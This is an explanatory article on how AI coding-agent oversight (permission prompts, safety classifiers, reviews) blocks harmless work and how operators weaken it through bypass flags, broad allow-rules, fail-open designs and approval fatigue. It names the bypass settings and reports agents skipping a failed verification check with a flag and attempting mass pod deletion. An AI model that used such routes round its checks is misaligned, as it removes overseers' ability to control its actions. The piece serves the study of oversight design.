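# When operators switch off AI agent oversight because it blocks work

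## How oversight of AI agents blocks work, and how it gets weakened

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions such as reading files, running commands and sending requests to other computers. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do this on a programmer's machine, often with much of the programmer's own access. A wrong command can delete data or leak a password, so vendors add checks, as do operators, the people or organisations that run agents and can change their controls. A check is any step that must allow an action before it runs. A person, a fixed rule or a classifier (here, a second model that judges whether an action is safe) can make the decision. Checks stop some harmful actions but also hold up a good deal of harmless work, and operators who tire of waiting can usually weaken the checks or switch them off.

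### One action, three checks

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to add a discount field to a web shop's order form. The agent has to read the existing code, edit some files, run the tests and change the structure of the database that holds the orders, which programmers call a migration. This is routine on a test copy, but on the live, or production, database it can take the shop down. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists attempted migrations on a production database in its examples from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour.

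The oldest check is the permission prompt. In Claude Code's Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent can read without asking but must wait for the developer's approval before most edits, commands and network requests. The agent has to ask before running the migration, but also before the edits and the test run that precede it. If the developer has gone to lunch, all of this work waits at the first prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that "you can't kick off a large task and walk away".

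In auto mode, a classifier replaces most permission prompts. The developer's own rules apply first. Reads and most edits inside the project then go through without review, and nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which receives the developer's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they cannot sway its decision. Anthropic's current documentation lists production migrations among the actions blocked by default. When the classifier blocks a migration, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason and looks for another approach, perhaps using the test database. The developer can clear many blocks by naming the exact action and what makes it dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the permission prompts return. In an unattended run, nobody can answer them, so the action does not happen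 and the agent continues without it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) compares how often manual approval and automatic review interrupt Codex users. Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox, a walled-off area where commands can do limited damage. In a count that OpenAI labels illustrative, 720 of 10,000 actions needed to leave the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720. OpenAI's classifier denied seven, and the agent found a safer path in four of those cases. The other three reached the user.

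Many companies also require a colleague to approve a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code, before the change goes into the live system. The migration then has to wait until a colleague is free to review it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) found that changes per developer per month at the company rose 51% in a year, and that AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Meta responded by letting an automated system review and merge the changes it scored as low-risk.

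Human review is a bottleneck where an organisation insists on it, but elsewhere it may barely slow an agent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular public GitHub repositories and found no recorded review for 61% of them. In repositories with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, the agents' went unreviewed slightly less often (29% against 35%), but their reviewers were frequently other AI agents. Humans alone reviewed 8% of the agent-written requests that got any review, against 25% of the human-written ones. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's in every month studied, with lower review coverage, though the gap was closing.

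### Why most blocks fall on harmless actions

Two numbers describe how a check performs. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks, and the miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. A third number, the base rate, describes the agent's work. It is the share of all actions that are dangerous.

Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by agents that its employees were running, and a miss rate of 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The second sample is tiny, and Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model, so the figures serve better as a worked example than as a current rating. Apply them to 100,000 actions, with three guesses at the base rate:

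| Dangerous actions per 100,000 | Dangerous, blocked | Dangerous, missed | Harmless, blocked | Share of blocks that hit harmless actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 32% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 83% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 98% |

The classifier's error rates are the same in every row, and only the proportion of dangerous actions changes. If *p* is that proportion (the base rate), *m* the miss rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of blocks that catch something dangerous is *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]. With Anthropic's miss and false positive rates, this share is one half when about one action in 210 is dangerous. When dangerous actions are rarer than that, most blocks are mistakes.

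It is hard to say what share of agent actions are dangerous. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade outlet, reported that OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, out of tens of millions of agent runs. That is fewer than one run in 10,000, and many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the monitor. But the monitor counted whole conversations after the fact, not individual actions, and it looked for misaligned behaviour, so it could have missed many ordinary mistakes. The figure makes the bottom rows of the table more plausible but doesn't prove them right.

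When real threats are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms, a problem that predates AI agents. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from a break-in. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% are real, and Axelsson thought nobody would care about the alarms by then. The share of intrusions caught matters much less. If the detector catches 70% of them instead of all of them, 58% of its alarms are still real at the one in 100,000 rate. Axelsson had no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms, so he lacked direct evidence and relied on studies of power stations and paper mills, which suggested that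 most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

A designer can reduce false positives by accepting more missed dangerous actions. Anthropic's classifier runs a quick filter, then takes a slower look at whatever the filter flags. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. In the middle row of the table, it would have blocked about 8,500 harmless actions and missed seven dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cuts the harmless blocks to 400 but raises the misses to 17. A permission prompt is the extreme case of blocking harmless work, since it stops every action it covers until somebody answers.

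### Four ways a check gets weaker

Designers can make a check fail open, so that an action goes ahead when the check breaks or cannot answer, or fail closed, so that the action is blocked. If the classifier times out just as the agent proposes its migration, a fail-open product runs the migration unreviewed, while a fail-closed one blocks it along with any harmless command that needs a verdict. Claude Code denies an action that gets no verdict. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, classes failing open as a flaw and attributes it to a wish to "fail functional" and keep support costs down.

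Someone can also switch the check off with bypass mode, a setting that lets an agent act without permission checks. Claude Code's version starts with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and Codex's is called Full Access. Claude Code shows a warning until the user has accepted it once. Its bypass mode keeps a few safeguards, including any outright bans the operator has written and a prompt before the agent deletes something like the user's home directory. In recent versions, the operator can remove that prompt too with the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`.

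Users can also weaken a check without switching it off, by adding exceptions. An allow-rule is a standing exception that lets a class of actions run unchecked. It can be as narrow as a single test command, but a rule that allows any command beginning with "python" exempts almost everything, because a Python command can do nearly anything a programmer can, including run the migration. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had written this rule. One person's settings always allowed a command that launches another Codex agent with that agent's checks off.

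Last, people approve prompts without reading them. They pay less attention to a prompt as it repeats, which psychologists call habituation. When the prompt asks for permission, this is usually called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts. That rate is weak evidence of inattention by itself, because if 100 actions in 100,000 are dangerous, a perfectly careful reader would approve 99.9%. Showing whether users read the prompts takes other evidence, such as an experiment that plants a dangerous command to see if they approve it.

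A designer chooses in advance to make a check fail open, which means letting actions through when the check is down, and that fault may be months away. The other ways of weakening oversight are responses to friction by people whose work a check has already interrupted. Trębacz and colleagues list all of them as consequences of asking for approval too often. The distinction is not perfectly clear, since a designer who wants to reduce support calls is anticipating friction, but it affects which remedy will work. Reducing false positives may persuade people to leave a classifier running, but a fail-open classifier will still let actions through when it is down.

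Some ways of bypassing a check leave it in place. One is an emergency override, which is permitted, recorded and temporary. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar feature in Codex. The user can pick a recently denied action and approve that exact action for a single retry. The classifier still reviews the retry and can refuse it again.

### Who can weaken a check

Users have the most ways to weaken oversight. They can approve prompts without reading them, write a broad allow-rule, or start the agent in bypass mode. A company's administrator can take away some of these options, but no setting can make users read the prompts. In Claude Code, an administrator can set the starting mode for everyone's sessions, but users can still switch to another mode. Forbidding bypass mode takes a separate setting.

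Users and administrators sometimes disagree about oversight. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes one such disagreement at the self-driving company Nuro. Engineers hated babysitting approval prompts, but the company considered skipping them too dangerous to allow. One engineer built a private substitute in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a human over Slack.

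The vendor decides what happens when a check fails, what the classifier blocks by default, and which mode new users start in. The starting mode affects even people who never open the settings. In August 2026 Anthropic began opening new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in auto mode, and later versions extended this to interactive sessions on every plan. Whether such a change weakens oversight depends on how carefully those users had been reading their permission prompts.

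A lab that runs its own agents is user, administrator and vendor at once. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes requirements that keep employees' agents inside the sandbox and that employees cannot override. Anthropic makes auto mode the default for its own staff. Such a company can tighten a check more thoroughly than any customer could, and it can also loosen one, even by retraining the classifier, without asking an outside vendor.

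### Why evidence from other fields bears on this

Anthropic changed its default only in August 2026, so nobody has yet observed operators working under the present controls for years. Older industries have long experience with similar situations, in which someone has a job to finish, a check that mostly stops harmless things, and a way to bypass it. Axelsson borrowed from paper mills for the same reason. Both comparisons carry the risk that the settings differ in ways that change behaviour.

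The closest comparison is the warning that interrupts a user when a web browser cannot confirm that a site is genuine. The cause is often a badly configured site rather than an attacker, and the user may click through. But the browser user chose to visit the site and has some idea what it is, while an agent's user has to judge a command they did not write.

In hospitals, prescribing software warns doctors about drug interactions, and nurses scan barcodes before giving a medicine. Staff under time pressure find ways around both, which makes hospitals a good place to study what people do when a control interferes with work they believe is right. However, clinicians are trained and licensed to make the decisions these controls check, whereas many people who run coding agents don't know what a given shell command does.

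Cloud services offer the most direct comparison for failing open, which means letting requests through unchecked when a check breaks. Their requests pass through software that checks identity, quotas or policy, and when that software breaks, engineers must either refuse every request or fail open. An ordinary program that is refused tries again or gives up, but an AI agent may look for a way around the check. In one case in Anthropic's log, a command to release new software failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with a flag that skipped the verification.

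## The economics of keeping or switching off a check

A check on an AI agent places a small burden on its operator for many actions and prevents a large loss on a few. Researchers in the economics of computer security encountered this trade-off well before AI agents existed, when they asked why people ignore advice about passwords, suspicious links and browser warnings. Some concluded that ignoring it can be sensible. Their reasoning leads to a simple rule for when an operator who weighs the burden against the benefits will leave a check on.

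### Why ignoring security advice can be rational

Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that users ignore security advice because it isn't worth the effort, although security experts have often blamed laziness or ignorance. Everyone who follows a piece of advice spends time and effort on it, often every day, but it helps only the few whom an attack would otherwise have hit. If the advice lowers a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δ*p*, and an attack costs a victim *H*, the advice is worth Δ*p* × *H* a year to the average user. If following it takes effort worth more than that, the advice does more harm than good, and Herley expected users to reject it.

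Herley's main example was phishing, in which a fake website collects people's passwords. Experts told users to inspect a site's address before logging in. About 180 million American adults were online at the time. Herley valued their time at twice the minimum wage, so a minute a day from each of them was worth $15.9 billion a year. Phishing losses were about $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user. Victims also lost time. If 0.37% of users fell victim each year and each spent ten hours sorting it out, the average was 2.2 minutes per user. Inspecting addresses for a minute a day would take each user 365 minutes a year, 164 times the average time lost to phishing.

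These estimates are rough, but the gap is so large that even big errors would not close it. If inspecting addresses took one second a day instead of a minute, the time would still be worth about $265 million a year, compared with $60 million in stolen money and $96 million in victims' clean-up time.

Many users had even less reason to follow security advice because somebody else covered their losses. Herley cited American banks that promised to refund stolen money in full, and a federal rule that capped a customer's liability at $50 if they reported the theft promptly. But he accepted that much security advice is beneficial, and in a note at the end he warned readers not to take the paper as encouragement to ignore security policies. He objected that advisers looked only at the benefit and ignored the time users spent following the advice.

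The argument is weaker where a warning changes what attackers do. Browsers show a certificate warning when they cannot confirm a site's identity. Herley found no evidence that these warnings had ever saved anyone from harm, but phishing sites almost never used certificates, because attackers preferred not to risk triggering a warning. Attackers might well have behaved differently without the warnings, so a count of users saved understates the warnings' value. An operator who judges a check only by the dangerous actions it has blocked can undervalue it in the same way.

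A check that costs more than it saves on average can still benefit people at higher risk. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, imagined an online job marketplace offering two-factor login, which asks for a code sent by text message as well as a password. They assumed a quarter of workers had weak passwords and ran a much higher risk of being hacked. Requiring two-factor login would cost $126 more than it saved per 1,000 workers, but if only the workers who stood to gain used it, it would save them $96 more than it cost.

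Redmiles and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether people make this calculation. They gave online workers a simulated bank account holding up to $5 of real money, told them the chance that a hacker would empty it (1%, 20% or 50%), and offered two-factor login with a stated level of protection. In the first round, which 125 people finished, 48% made the choice that paid best once the researchers had put a price on their time, about what random choice would produce. In the second round, 58% did. At the lowest risk, two-factor login never paid for itself, yet only 33% made the best choice in the first round, which by the paper's definition means that most people switched it on anyway. At the highest risk, 63% made the best choice in the first round and 75% in the second. People responded to risk and learned from experience, but their choices were far less accurate than Herley's argument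 requires, and some people used more protection than was worthwhile.

Among the checks on AI agents, permission prompts fit Herley's argument best because someone has to answer every one, whereas a classifier interrupts the user only when it blocks something.

### The compliance budget

Herley mostly estimated the burden of one piece of advice at a time. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) considered the combined burden of everything an employer asks. They interviewed 17 employees of two large companies and found that whether people followed security policies depended on the burdens and benefits they saw for themselves and for the company. They proposed that each employee has a limited budget of effort for security and complies up to some threshold, after which compliance declines. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a slide presentation that summarises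 the work, adds that the perceived burden matters more than the measurable one, and that the burden builds up from task to task.

A developer may therefore accept a prompt at nine in the morning but refuse the same prompt at four, after approving 60 others, resetting a password and waiting for a code review, even though it takes no longer to answer. A new check can also weaken the old ones because, as Herley also argued, people who have used up their budget can take on another demand only by dropping something else.

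Seventeen interviews can suggest that such a limit exists but cannot show where it lies. Nobody can measure an employee's budget in advance, so the idea is better at explaining a refusal afterwards than at predicting one. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *“Comply or Die” Is Dead*, followed up with 126 interviews at an energy company and a survey of 1,256 employees. Effort was a major reason for breaking the rules, but more patience would not have helped the employees who misunderstood the risk or those who could not comply at all, for example because the company's encrypted USB drives were too small for their files.

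### A break-even rule

An operator can do a sum like Herley's for each action that an agent proposes. The benefit of a check is the harm it prevents, counting only the part that the operator would have had to bear. The costs are the harmless work that it blocks and the expense of running it. The operator gains by keeping the check as long as

*p* · *r* · *s* · *H* > *a* · *c* + *k*

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
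|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of actions that are dangerous | 1 in 10,000 |
| *r* | Recall, the share of dangerous actions that the check blocks | 0.83 |
| *s* | Share of the harm that the operator bears | 0.5 |
| *H* | Harm done by one dangerous action | $5,000 |
| *a* | False positive rate | 0.4% or 8.5% |
| *c* | Cost of wrongly blocking one harmless action | $20 or $1 |
| *k* | Cost of running the check, per action | $0 |

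The recall and the false positive rates come from Anthropic's tests of its classifier, where 8.5% was the rate for the quick first-stage filter on its own. The other values are only illustrative. (Strictly, *a* applies to the harmless actions alone, but these are so nearly all of the actions that the difference disappears in rounding.)

With these values, the check saves the operator about $0.21 per action (0.0001 × 0.83 × 0.5 × $5,000). If a wrong block costs $20, perhaps 15 minutes of a developer's time, the check breaks even at a false positive rate of about 1%. The operator keeps the check at a rate of 0.4%, where wrong blocks cost $0.08 per action, but switches it off at 8.5%, where they cost $1.70, eight times what the check saves.

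The quick filter also catches a larger share of dangerous actions than the full classifier, but the example uses the same recall for both. Including the difference would barely change the result, because the extra catches would be worth less than three cents per action, while the extra wrong blocks would cost $1.62.

If a wrong block costs only $1, the break-even rate rises to about 21%, and even the 8.5% filter is worth keeping. Designers can therefore help keep a check in use by reducing the cost of each mistake as well as the number of mistakes. According to Anthropic, a false positive in auto mode "costs a single retry". *ReplayRCA* (2026) offers some support from an experiment in which AI supervisors could intervene in other agents' work. One supervisor raised false alarms on eight of 25 runs that were going to succeed anyway, but interventions on such runs changed the score by at most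 0.8 points. However, the score measures the outcome of the task and leaves out the time people spend waiting for it. A wrong block that stops an overnight job at 11 p.m. can mean losing a whole night's work.

Classifiers and permission prompts differ in their running cost, *k*. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the computing its classifier uses, so for them *k* is little more than the cost of a short delay. If a developer's time costs $72 an hour, a ten-second prompt costs $0.20, whether or not the action is harmless. In the example, even someone who read the prompts and never missed a dangerous action would save only $0.25.

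*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Turan set the penalty at 1 for stopping a safe action and 50 for letting through an action that should never run, and found that an automated guard did best by sending almost everything to a human. The example here weighs harm even more heavily, at $2,500 against $20, or 125 to 1. The difference is the base rate. Turan deliberately collected hard cases, and 83 of the 125 test actions needed approval or an outright block. An operator who tunes a check on a collection like this will probably make it much too strict for ordinary work.

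### When the check breaks

If the classifier's server goes down and the check fails closed, it blocks every action, safe or dangerous, so its false positive rate and recall are both 100%. The cost in lost work rises from $0.08 to $20 per action, while the expected saving rises only from $0.21 to $0.25, so the check costs 80 times what it saves.

During an outage, a block is also no longer evidence that an action is dangerous. While the 0.4% classifier is working, about one in 49 blocked actions is dangerous. Overriding a randomly chosen block would then save about $20 of work at an expected loss of $51, so the operator does better to respect it. During the outage, a blocked action is no more likely to be dangerous than any other, and the expected loss from overriding it is only $0.25. A developer who knows the server is down can see that overriding makes sense without doing this calculation.

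Operators are under the most pressure to bypass a check during an outage. The outage stops every team that depends on the check at the same time, including people whose work it had never blocked before and managers with the authority to turn it off. A retry that costs $1 on a normal day doesn't help either, because the check will block the retry too.

The 80-fold figure is too high if a blocked agent stops and waits, because it does not propose hundreds more actions at $20 each. The figure is also based on an accidental outage, but an attacker who can disable a check can strike while it is down. If more than about one action in 125 is dangerous during an outage, blocking everything is worth the cost.

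### Reviewers and queues

Human review can seize up without anything breaking. Queueing theory has a simple formula for a single reviewer who takes requests in order, when requests arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others. On average, the time between making a request and getting an answer is

wait = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where capacity and arrivals are both numbers of requests per hour. A reviewer who can handle ten an hour and receives eight will keep people waiting for half an hour. At 9.5 arrivals the wait is two hours, and at 9.9 it is ten. The review itself still takes six minutes on average. If arrivals reach capacity, the queue grows without limit.

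Near the limit, each request also delays the people behind it. One extra request adds a total of capacity / (capacity − arrivals)² hours of waiting. With a capacity of ten requests per hour, that is 2.5 hours when eight arrive per hour and 40 hours when 9.5 do, and the person who made the request bears only a small part of that wait. *Queue & AI* (2026) applies queueing theory to teams whose members check work drafted by AI. AI can reduce the human time per task and still lengthen the average wait. It relieves an overloaded team only if checking the drafts and fixing the errors that slip through together take less human time than doing the work by hand.

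In the break-even rule, *k* should include the cost of waiting for review, because harmless actions wait too. If waiting costs $40 an hour, a half-hour wait costs $20, and even a reviewer who catches everything is worth using only for actions with at least a one in 125 chance of being dangerous. If reviewers get busier and the wait grows to two hours, the threshold rises to about one in 31, so fewer actions are worth sending to them.

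Reviewers can shorten the queue by reading less carefully. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, cutting the average review from six minutes to five shortens the wait from two hours to 24 minutes. Reviewers then catch a smaller share of problems, but this is much harder to notice than the shorter queue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the result, in which agents produce more than people can review and people start approving by reflex. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails.

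Turan simulated a reviewer who made no mistakes on the first 25 actions and became steadily less reliable after that. The reviewer let through 57% of dangerous actions when the guard sent every action for review, but 42% got through when the guard sent only 64% of actions. The simulation shows that more review can make an agent less safe if reviewers tire this way, but Turan assumed the fatigue and did not measure it in real people.

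An organisation can protect the quality of review by limiting reviewers' hours. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a fixed cap, such as 100 hours a week across all of an institution's examiners. The cap prevents overload, but the backlog still grows if work arrives faster than reviewers can handle it. When a request will miss its deadline, *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, postpones it with notice, rejects it or passes responsibility to someone else. It never treats an expired request as approved. This prevents unreviewed actions, but the resulting delays push operators towards a bypass, just as an outage does.

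### Harm that falls on others

The break-even rule leaves out harm that the operator does not have to pay for. Suppose *s* falls from 0.5 to 0.1, as it might if an agent leaked customers' data and the customers suffered most of the damage. The check is then worth only about $0.04 per action to the operator. Even the 0.4% classifier costs $0.08 per action, so the operator switches it off, although it prevents about $0.42 of harm per action when everyone's losses are counted. In this example, an operator who bears less than about a fifth of the harm will switch off a check that benefits society overall. Laws or contracts that make operators pay for more of the damage would raise *s* and keep more checks on.

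When a check blocks an agent, the developer may lose an afternoon of work, but if the agent deletes a database, the harm falls on the company. The engineers at Nuro who hated approval prompts and the managers who thought it too dangerous to skip them may each have been right about how the prompts affected them. Kirlappos and colleagues found that companies rewarded employees for productivity but not for security, and that line managers often went along with employees' shortcuts. If developers can switch off a check themselves, they may give little weight to the harm the company could suffer.

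### Risks that operators cannot see

Operators rarely know *p*. In the example, the 0.4% classifier is worth keeping if more than about one action in 26,000 is dangerous. An operator would need about 78,000 unchecked actions without an accident to be 95% confident that the rate was lower. A short run without accidents is weak evidence that the rate is low. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, an agent still has a 61% chance of getting through 5,000 unchecked actions without an accident. Kirlappos and colleagues heard from employees who had broken a rule many times, seen nothing bad happen, and concluded that breaking it could not be very risky.

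Very rare disasters are even harder to learn about. Suppose each action in the example also had a one in ten million chance of causing a $10 million loss. An operator whose agents take 1,000 actions a day would meet this disaster about once in 27 years, yet it would triple the value of the check, from $0.21 to $0.62 per action. When rare disasters make up most of the average harm, operators can't learn that average from everyday experience. This limits Herley's criticism that security experts dwell on worst cases when users care about average harm. A small company may also discount such a loss because it would go bankrupt before paying for all of it, which is another way *s* can fall.

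Anthropic describes an internal near miss of this kind. In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units that run software on a computing cluster, and queued deletions that would have cut off training jobs on hundreds of specialised chips. The classifier stopped it. Publishing such cases helps because operators see every delay a check causes but seldom learn what would have happened without it.

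Even people who recognise a risk may give it less weight than a delay. Kirlappos and colleagues asked employees to imagine that coworkers needed restricted files before a deadline, but that getting access would take about a week. The most popular answer, chosen by 32.6%, was to email the files to the whole work group. Respondents rated this four out of five for severity, but in their comments most described missing the deadline as a definite harm and the security breach as only a potential one. Because the scenario was hypothetical, the answers are better evidence of how employees justified a shortcut than of how often they took one. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Dark Reading, in *End Users Buck Security Advice For Economic Reasons*, that such choices were not irrational, because many of the threats "aren't salient" to users.

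### Rivals, and checks that stay off

Competition can make a check not worth its cost even if the risk stays the same. If a rival drops its checks and releases products sooner, a company that keeps its own may lose more customers with each delay. In the example, raising the cost of a wrong block from $20 to $60 lowers the break-even false positive rate to about 0.35%, so the classifier with a 0.4% rate now costs more than it saves. Both companies could end up without checks, and neither would have a lasting advantage over the other.

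The gains from fewer interruptions could be large enough to matter in such a race. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that oversight can undermine the main attraction of agents, which is that they work on their own. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, although the most productive developers may have adopted it first. Auto mode keeps a classifier running, so operators may be able to get part of this gain without giving up oversight.

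The break-even rule also assumes that operators will switch a check back on when it becomes worthwhile again. Redmiles and colleagues found that people tended to repeat their first decision. Those who chose two-factor login in the first round had about 83 times the odds of choosing it in the second, even though the researchers had reassigned the risks. Some of this repetition may come from a lasting preference for caution, not from inertia.

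A sensible bypass would become expensive if the operator left it in place out of inertia after the check was working again. Suppose an operator bypasses the broken check for 100 actions, saving $19.75 on each, or $1,975 in all. Once the server recovers, leaving the 0.4% classifier off costs about $0.13 per action. At 1,000 actions a day, the operator would lose the entire saving in a little over two weeks.

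## Field studies of browser security warnings

Redmiles and colleagues had to simulate a bank account to observe how people weigh a security measure against its drawbacks, whereas browser makers can observe millions of real choices. Someone who sees a full-page security warning can turn back, or dismiss it and continue, and many users let their browser report which they did. The click-through rate is the share of warnings that users dismiss. Some researchers instead report adherence, the share of warnings at which users turn back.

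### Twenty-five million warnings

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) counted 25.4 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users, mostly in May and June 2013. Malware (malicious software) and phishing warnings appeared when someone tried to open a site on Google's list of dangerous sites, and that list was nearly always right. Certificate warnings were much less reliable, because the browser usually could not tell an attacker from a badly configured site.

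| Warning | Click-through in Firefox | Click-through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users heeded five of the six warnings, although laboratory studies had led many security experts to think that users ignored nearly every warning. Within each browser, users dismissed certificate warnings three to five times as often as the more accurate malware and phishing warnings. Herley's argument predicts this, since a warning that is usually wrong is less useful to the reader. However, the warnings also differed in wording and in the harm they described, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of accuracy.

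People may disbelieve a warning even when it is accurate. Chrome's click-through rate for malware warnings varied from week to week between 11.2% and 24.9%, while Firefox's stayed within one percentage point of its average. If a page loaded a single item from a listed site, such as an advertisement, Chrome blocked the whole page with a warning, whereas Firefox left out the item without showing one. Akhawe and Felt suspected that when Chrome blocked a well-known site this way, users trusted the site and disbelieved the warning. A developer may react the same way when a classifier blocks an agent from using a familiar tool.

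The data came from people who had agreed to share usage statistics, about 1% of users in Firefox's case. Akhawe and Felt thought these volunteers might click through dialogs more readily than most people, which would make the true rates lower. The figure for Firefox's certificate warnings is the weakest because it rests on only 10,976 warnings, all shown to people running pre-release versions. The use of pre-release versions does not explain the gap between the browsers, though, because users of Chrome's beta version dismissed 73.3% of certificate warnings.

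### Why Chrome users dismissed twice as many certificate warnings

Dismissing a certificate warning took one click in Chrome and three in Firefox, but Akhawe and Felt doubted that the extra clicks mattered much. About 85% of the Firefox users who reached the last step completed it. For malware and phishing warnings, Chrome required two clicks and Firefox one, yet Chrome users dismissed more of these warnings. People seem to decide once whether to proceed, and an extra click rarely changes that decision.

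The warnings also looked different. Firefox's had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title, which probably deterred some people from clicking through. The two browsers may also have attracted different kinds of users. Akhawe and Felt thought neither difference could explain most of the gap, since both also applied to malware and phishing warnings, where the browsers' click-through rates were much closer.

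Part of the gap came from warnings that the click-through rate leaves out. Chrome had a built-in list of important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter, where users could not dismiss a certificate warning. A fifth of Chrome's certificate warnings allowed no override, compared with 1% of Firefox's. If Chrome users would always have turned back at those warnings even with the option to continue, the list could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers' click-through rates.

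The browsers also differed in how long they remembered a dismissed certificate warning. Firefox by default stored a permanent exception for the site, whereas Chrome kept no lasting record and showed the warning again. Akhawe and Felt imagined a user who meets two sites with certificate errors, turns back from one and visits the other nine times. In Firefox this user sees two warnings and dismisses one, a click-through rate of 50%. The same behaviour in Chrome produces ten warnings and nine dismissals, a rate of 90%.

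Approval rates for AI agents have the same problem. Anthropic's 97% figure is a share of prompts, not of people or kinds of command. A developer who approves the same test command 40 times adds 40 approvals to the total, while one who writes an allow-rule after the first prompt adds one. Two equally careful groups of users could therefore have quite different approval rates.

### Attention and technical skill

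Chrome users responded to certificate warnings quickly. Of those who dismissed a warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds. Those who turned back took longer, with 47% deciding within 3.5 seconds. Users clicked the link for a fuller explanation on only 1.6% of warnings.

Users were quickest to dismiss the error they met most often. More than half of Chrome's certificate warnings concerned a certificate from an issuer the browser did not trust. Users dismissed 81.8% of these, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates caused 17.6% of the warnings, and users dismissed 57.4% of those, about half of them within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt read the pattern as a sign of fatigue. But some users may have been responding sensibly to a difference between the errors, since an untrusted issuer usually triggers a warning on every visit to a site, while an expired certificate comes as a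 surprise on a site that used to work. In either case, the 24-point difference in dismissal rates suggests that at least a minority of users took in what the warning said.

Users who appeared to be more technical often dismissed more warnings. Among Firefox users, those on Linux dismissed 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for those on Windows. People running Chrome's nightly test version dismissed 54.8% of malware warnings, compared with 23.2% for people running the ordinary version. Little malware targets Linux, so Linux users may have had some reason to feel safe, but Linux offers no protection against a fake login page. Akhawe and Felt suggested that experts might trust their own computers more, be curious about blocked sites, or feel patronised.

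Linux users were one exception to this pattern, dismissing fewer of Chrome's malware warnings than Windows users did. The study also inferred people's skill from their choice of software rather than from a test. Still, many people who run coding agents are programmers, and these figures give no reason to expect programmers to respect a check more than other people do.

### Redesigning the warning

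Google next tested how much of the gap came from the warning's design. In August 2013, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues randomly assigned Chrome users to one of seven certificate warnings and recorded 130,754 showings (*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, 2014). The seven included Chrome's usual warning and a near-exact copy of Firefox's. Since everyone was using Chrome, differences between the two browsers' users could not affect the result.

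Users clicked through 67.9% of the usual warnings and 56.1% of the Firefox copies, so appearance explained about 12 points of the 37-point gap. The real Firefox warning also had a final pop-up, where about 15% of users turned back. Including it in the copy might have narrowed the gap by another eight points. The researchers concluded that design accounted for a third to a half of the gap.

Most of the details they tested had little effect. They added an image of a policeman or a criminal staring at the user, because earlier research had found that people behave more responsibly when they feel watched. The policeman made no useful difference, and the criminal lowered the click-through rate by only 1.4 points. Removing the human figure from the Firefox copy, or restyling the copy to look like a Google product, changed the rate by less than half a point. The Firefox copy required two clicks,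 and 98% of users who made the first also made the second.

A bigger redesign had a much larger effect. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues replaced the technical wording with a plain statement that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information. They also made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the option to proceed behind a grey link marked "Advanced". In an experiment with users of pre-release versions of the browser, adherence to the warning rose from 30.9% to 58.3%. The new text in the old layout reached only 32.1%, so nearly all the gain came from the layout.

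When Chrome adopted the new warning in August 2014, adherence among ordinary users rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% around the turn of the year, which makes novelty an unlikely explanation for the rise. Most users saw at most one certificate warning a month, so few had much chance to get used to it.

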